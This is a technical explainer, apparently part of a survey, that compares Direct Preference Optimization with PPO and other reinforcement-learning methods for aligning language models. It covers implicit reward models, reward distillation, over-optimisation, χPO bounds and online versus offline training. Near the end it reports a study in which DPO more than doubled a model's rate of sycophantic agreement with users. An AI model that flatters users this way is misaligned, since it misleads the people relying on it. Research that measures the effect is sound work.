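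An explicit reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO and could make similar mistakes. But Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared explicit reward models with DPO's implicit one in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, and Fisch and colleagues cite the result as evidence that explicit models are more accurate and generalise better. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also lists weaker generalisation as a trade-off for DPO's simplicity.

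*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* attributes the gap to the implicit reward's reliance on surface tokens. An explicit reward model scores a response from the hidden embedding of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses that mean the same thing. An implicit reward adds up log-ratios for the particular tokens in the response. Training on "The answer is no" therefore has less effect on the implicit reward of "That is incorrect", which shares few of its tokens. This suggests that the implicit reward should do worst on rewordings and translations, which is roughly what the paper finds.

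If explicit reward models generalise better than implicit ones, a policy could learn from an explicit model without reinforcement learning. Fisch and colleagues call this reward distillation. They fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the policy so that the difference in implicit reward between two responses matches the difference the reward model gives. The loss is REBEL's squared loss with a fixed reference policy. Every target difference is finite, so minimising the loss does not require pushing a rejected response's probability towards zero.

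Distillation still needs coverage. The proof that it reaches the RLHF optimum assumes that the training pairs include every possible response. If the pairs contained only A and B, the three policies at the start of this section would still tie. But these pairs need no human labels, so a developer can generate as many as the budget allows, including some with C, though the reward model still has to score C correctly.

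Adding a forward KL penalty discourages the policy from dropping responses that the reference policy produces. One justification for the penalty is pessimism, meaning that the policy should do well even under the least favourable of the rewards that fit the data about equally well. If only A and B appear in the data, a very small penalty selects probabilities of 0.304, 0.496 and 0.200 for A, B and C, which leaves C's probability unchanged.

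Their main experiment used training sets of 30,000 pairs of summaries, biased so that the longer one won between 20% and 80% of the time. They scored the results with a separate reward model that tended to favour longer summaries. When the longer summary won no more than half the time, every version with distillation beat DPO and IPO. The best version used five reward models trained on data with different length biases. Pessimism without distillation did no better than the distilled versions.

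On ordinary helpfulness data, the advantage nearly disappeared. The five-model version beat the supervised model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. This suggests that distillation helps mainly when the data is flawed.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the quality of its responses still rises and then falls, as in two-stage RLHF. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the decline often began before the end of the first epoch. The faulty proxy in DPO is the implicit reward, whose margin on the recorded pairs keeps growing while the policy moves towards responses for which that reward is unreliable.

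Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether the data simply contain too little information or whether DPO uses them badly. They argue that much of the fault lies with the KL penalty. Let Δ be the error in the learned reward gap between two responses. An error that is small under the reference policy can be large under another policy π, but only to this extent:

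$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta|\;\le\;\sqrt{C^{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\Delta^2]},\qquad C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The gap compares each response π chooses with a second response from the reference policy. $C^\pi$ is the chi-squared divergence up to a constant. If a policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in a million, $C^\pi$ is a million, but the KL divergence is only 13.8. The chi-squared divergence therefore tracks how unreliable the reward has become, while the KL divergence badly understates it.

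Since a chi-squared penalty alone doesn't permit the inversion for every response, Huang and colleagues add the KL penalty back. Their method, χPO, changes DPO's implicit reward from $\beta\log u$ to $\beta(u+\log u)$, where $u$ is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's, and clips the margin. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can make a response at most about 11 times as likely as under the reference policy, up to a constant factor, compared with up to 22,000 times under KL alone.

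Their guarantee compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi'$. With a suitable β, the shortfall in expected reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, R the largest reward, V the largest gap between implicit rewards, and |Π| the number of policies in the class. Only the coverage of $\pi'$ matters. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered policy in the class.

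A small example of theirs shows the difference. The reference policy gives a safe answer half the time and a worthless one 49% of the time, and two rare answers have 0.5% each. The safe answer has a reward of 0.5. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. With 100 pairs, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears, and the learner may then guess wrong. This is what follows if it does:

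| | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the safe answer, β = 0.1 | 40% | 93% |
| Probability of the overrated answer, β = 0.1 | 60% | 3% |
| Expected true reward, β = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Expected true reward, best β | 0.42 | 0.48 |

DPO at β = 0.1 also lowers the probability of every answer in the data, including the safe one, so this is another case of likelihood displacement. Huang and colleagues prove that adding a supervised term to DPO doesn't prevent failure on a construction of this kind. The existing guarantees for DPO with a supervised term assume that the class of policies is convex, which isn't true for neural networks.

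χPO offers less protection against displacement than this example suggests. When both responses have become less likely than under the reference policy, $u$ is close to zero and $u+\log u$ is almost the same as $\log u$. In the last row of the displaced pair, χPO's margin is 1.205 and DPO's is 1.2, so the χPO loss is just as satisfied with that outcome. The difference comes earlier in training, because χPO multiplies the push on each response by $1+u$. As the rejected response becomes less likely, the push on it weakens relative to the push on the preferred one.

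The guarantee also relies on the strong assumptions that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs come from the reference policy, and the policy class contains the optimal policy. The factor $e^{2R}$ rises from 7.4 when rewards range up to 1 to about 22,000 when they range up to 5. The best β depends on $C^{\pi'}$, which nobody knows in advance.

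## Does DPO do as well as reinforcement learning in practice?

On a fixed set of comparisons, DPO usually does somewhat worse than well-tuned reinforcement learning, and on programming problems it has done much worse. Most of the difference disappears when DPO trains on fresh responses from the policy as it learns. In the first experiments, however, DPO did better than reinforcement learning.

### The 2023 experiments

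Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on models of at most 6 billion parameters. In the most controlled test, they trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so they could measure the reward and KL divergence of every policy. Across 22 training runs with several methods, DPO got the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. No policy can get a higher reward than π* at a given divergence, so that version of PPO must not have reached the optimum.

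"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" compares DPO with PPO on Reddit summaries, using the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, which always picks the most likely token. At high temperatures, PPO could do as badly as the base model. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time in a sample of 272, with a standard error of about three points. In the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked about concision and 47% when it didn't. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

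The PPO baselines varied in strength. For film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues tuned PPO themselves. PPO's 57% on summaries looks low beside the 77.6% cited for PPO in the REBEL experiments on the same Reddit task, although that model was different and the judging prompt may have been too. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model but found no settings at which it beat the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia base model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 sampling or better.

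### PPO with better tuning

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) showed that comparisons with PPO depend on how PPO is set up. The paper reports training the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on APPS, a set of programming problems, and counts a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed the tests. On the introductory problems, the supervised model solved 38.6%, and ordinary PPO reduced this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages within each batch brought it back to 38.1%. Using larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and also letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised it to 44.4%.

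Iterative DPO generates new responses, labels them, trains on the resulting pairs and can repeat the cycle. It solved 34.2% of the same problems, so it would have beaten the first PPO setup by 16 percentage points, but it lost to the last by 10.

| Test | Model | Supervised | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, reward-model score | Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
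| Share of safe responses | Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| APPS, introductory | Code Llama 7B | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS, introductory | Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests | Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

When GPT-4 compared dialogue responses directly, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. DPO's safety depended heavily on the starting model and the preference data. Starting from a general instruction-following model, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time, while PPO reached 99.5% from the same start. DPO rose to 71.8% after supervised training on safe responses from the dataset, and to 95.8% once Xu and colleagues also removed pairs in which both responses had the same safety label. Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its responses were much less helpful.

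DPO's score of zero on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems, is probably the least informative result in the table. The model was trained on correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, and after one pass it was writing meaningless snippets. The run seems to have collapsed, which poor coverage makes possible, so the score probably doesn't measure what DPO can do on code. PPO also had a nearly perfect reward here, because running the tests shows whether a program works. The coding results therefore don't show which method learns better from human preferences.

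*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made a closer comparison of the two methods. Both started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, and DPO was trained on the same preference comparisons as PPO's reward model. PPO scored higher with all five datasets, but its average lead across 11 benchmarks was only 0.7 points.

| Skill | PPO minus DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
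| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO led DPO in coding with every dataset, but its lead in safety comes from only one, a collection of votes by Chatbot Arena users, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. With the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe than DPO on average.

The choice of data affected scores far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's accuracy on school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but raised its overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. For a developer with limited computing power, PPO's 0.7-point lead may not justify running a reward model and a value model and generating text throughout training.

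### Five explanations for the online advantage

PPO differs from DPO in its loss, its reward model and its source of responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolates the effect of the response source by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. The team relabelled four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters. They trained the offline policies directly on those labels. For the online policies, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and used it to label new responses during training. Most policies had 770 million parameters.

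At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons. They also reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the clearest leads in summarisation and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on everything the online run generated, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena data |
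| The offline responses are of low quality | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy on the recorded pairs with its win rate | Almost no correlation |
| Contrasting two responses is a bad way to train | Fine-tune on the winning response only | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena data |
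| The policies are too small | Train policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

An offline run that replays the online data in the original order reproduces the online run exactly. Shuffling changes only when each pair appears, yet in the first test it removed most of the benefit, although light shuffling did no harm. So the pairs seem to help most when they resemble what the policy would write at that point in training.

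The third result is that offline policies ranked 60–70% of the recorded pairs correctly and online policies slightly under half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. An online policy soon moves away from the recorded responses, so its ranking of them has little bearing on what it writes.

The evidence against coverage as an explanation for the gap is weaker than it appears from the table. When the policy trained only on winning responses, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. With the IPO loss, larger policies also benefited more from the shuffled data on two of three tasks. Coverage could therefore explain more of the gap for large models than it did for these small ones.

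Offline training improved when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, but widening the quality gap between the two responses didn't help by itself. This is hard to reconcile with the success of the pairs used for Olmo 3, where a strong model wrote one response and a weak model the other, although those models were much larger and faced different tests. Tang and colleagues also compared the methods at equal KL divergence, not equal compute, and online training needs extra compute for a preference model and for generating text.

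### When judging is easier than writing

The online advantage is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same comparisons as DPO, and sampling from the policy adds no new information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the equivalence described earlier, then examines why it fails in practice.

One experiment compared offline and online DPO by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with the same loss and settings for both. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a pair. Online DPO had a clearly higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4o. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

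The evidence counted against several explanations. Both versions of DPO used the same regularisation, so weaker regularisation towards the reference policy could not fully explain the difference. Nearly tripling the training set with new prompts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made the optimisation easier. Online DPO still improved the offline policy when every training response came from a single model, so the improvement did not depend on the reward model having more varied training data than the policy.

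Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, even with the same starting model and data. Swamy and colleagues argue that this is because judging a response is often simpler than producing one. Their example is a maze, where judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy that produces routes must know which way to turn in every cell.

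An ordinary reward model only has to score finished responses, while DPO's token log-ratios also have to be right at every step. Reinforcement learning first finds a simple reward and then computes the policy from it, so it needs to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

If this explanation is right, online training should stop helping when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first limited summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan, and online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most. They then rewarded summaries for sharing words, in order, with a particular human-written summary. Anyone who knew this reward would know that summary and could copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, even though improvement was still possible, as another pass of offline DPO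 showed. In a separate test, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy. This suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple.

The account fits these results better than the other explanations do, but the tests are not decisive. A reward model can hardly learn to score overlap with a summary it is not given, so any theory in which online training needs a good reward model would also predict failure there. Two-word summaries also leave less room for one policy to beat another. The account also predicts that the gap should vanish with enough human comparisons, but in the experiments it stayed at about 10 to 12 points for every dataset size. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to the full dataset still being too small.

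### How fresh do the samples need to be?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often DPO gets new responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on ordinary chat requests, where a reward model scored the responses. Offline DPO used only responses from the starting model. Online DPO generated new responses with the latest policy at every step. Semi-online DPO updated the generating model every few steps.

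Each mathematics pair contained a randomly chosen correct answer and a randomly chosen incorrect one, and each chat pair contained the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. GPT-4o was the judge for the chat results below.

| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
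| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved 59% of GRPO's improvement on Math500, but only 27% on AlpacaEval 2 and 39% on Arena-Hard. Online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, closed the whole gap on Math500 and AlpacaEval 2 and about three-quarters of it on Arena-Hard. When an older GPT-4 model was the judge, online DPO was also ahead of GRPO on Arena-Hard, so the remaining difference between the two methods is small enough to depend on the judge.

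The samples need not come from the latest version of the model. On mathematics, updating the generating model every 100 steps gave a Math500 score of 58.9, as good as updating it every step. On chat, training was too unstable with updates every 100 steps, but updating every 5 or 10 steps worked. Longer intervals are useful because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the next update.

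Online DPO is less simple than offline DPO and has other problems. On mathematics, keeping the reference policy fixed made response lengths more likely to collapse, and accuracy fell when they did. Updating the reference avoided this, but training then no longer targets π* for the original reference. The policy's token choices also became much less varied in every online run on mathematics. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both tasks together avoided this drop, scoring 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2.

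These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, but they are consistent with the earlier studies' findings about what offline DPO lacks. They also suggest that the DPO loss itself does little to hurt performance. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent succeeded at 21% of its tasks when its planner was trained with DPO and 18% when it was trained with GRPO. The paper suggests that comparing pairs suits choosing between plans, though the three-point gap could easily be noise.

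### Where developers use DPO now

Many developers now use DPO first and then reinforcement learning. *Tülu 3* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then what it named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows the same order, using GRPO for the last stage of its 32-billion-parameter model, with 16 responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.1. *Olmo 3* keeps the sequence and reports that a model trained with DPO is a better starting point for reinforcement learning than one with supervised fine-tuning alone. *Bielik v3 Small* (2025) describes DPO-Positive followed by GRPO, with a KL coefficient of only 0.001.

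This division of labour fits the evidence. A program can check a mathematical answer, so online training gets a reliable reward with little compute. Tone and helpfulness can't be checked this way, but preference pairs for them are easy to collect or synthesise. A later stage of reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily undo the effects of DPO, however. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agree with users sycophantically. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The pairs written by a strong and a weak model raised the rate more than pairs judged by GPT did.

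### Recipes without a KL penalty

The reinforcement learning that follows DPO often has a different objective from the one DPO was derived from. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used open recipe for training reasoning models, removes the KL term. It argues that the penalty suits RLHF, which aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but is unnecessary when a model learns to reason at length, because the model can then move a long way. DAPO also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

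The penalty interferes with training partly because it grows with response length. Suppose a response has 10,000 tokens and the policy diverges from the reference by an average of 0.05 per token, for a total of 500. With OLMo 2's coefficient of 0.1, the penalty would be 50, which is 25 times the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer under DAPO's rule. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty would be 0.5.

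In principle, the policy doesn't have to move that far. If the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a policy that keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence from the reference of log 10, or about 2.3, however long the answers are. With a coefficient of 0.001, π* is almost exactly this policy. Training doesn't reach this policy directly, and along the way it changes the style and length of the reasoning as well as the answers.

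Papers still differ on whether to use the KL penalty and where to apply it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) keeps it in its analysis of GRPO, while *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) switches it off in both places it can enter, the reward and the loss. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, PPO puts the penalty in the reward, so its limits on the size of each update also affect the penalty, while GRPO puts the penalty in the loss and applies it separately.

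Without the KL penalty, how a policy divides its probability among correct solutions depends on the starting model, the training algorithm and when the developers stop training, rather than on the closed form.
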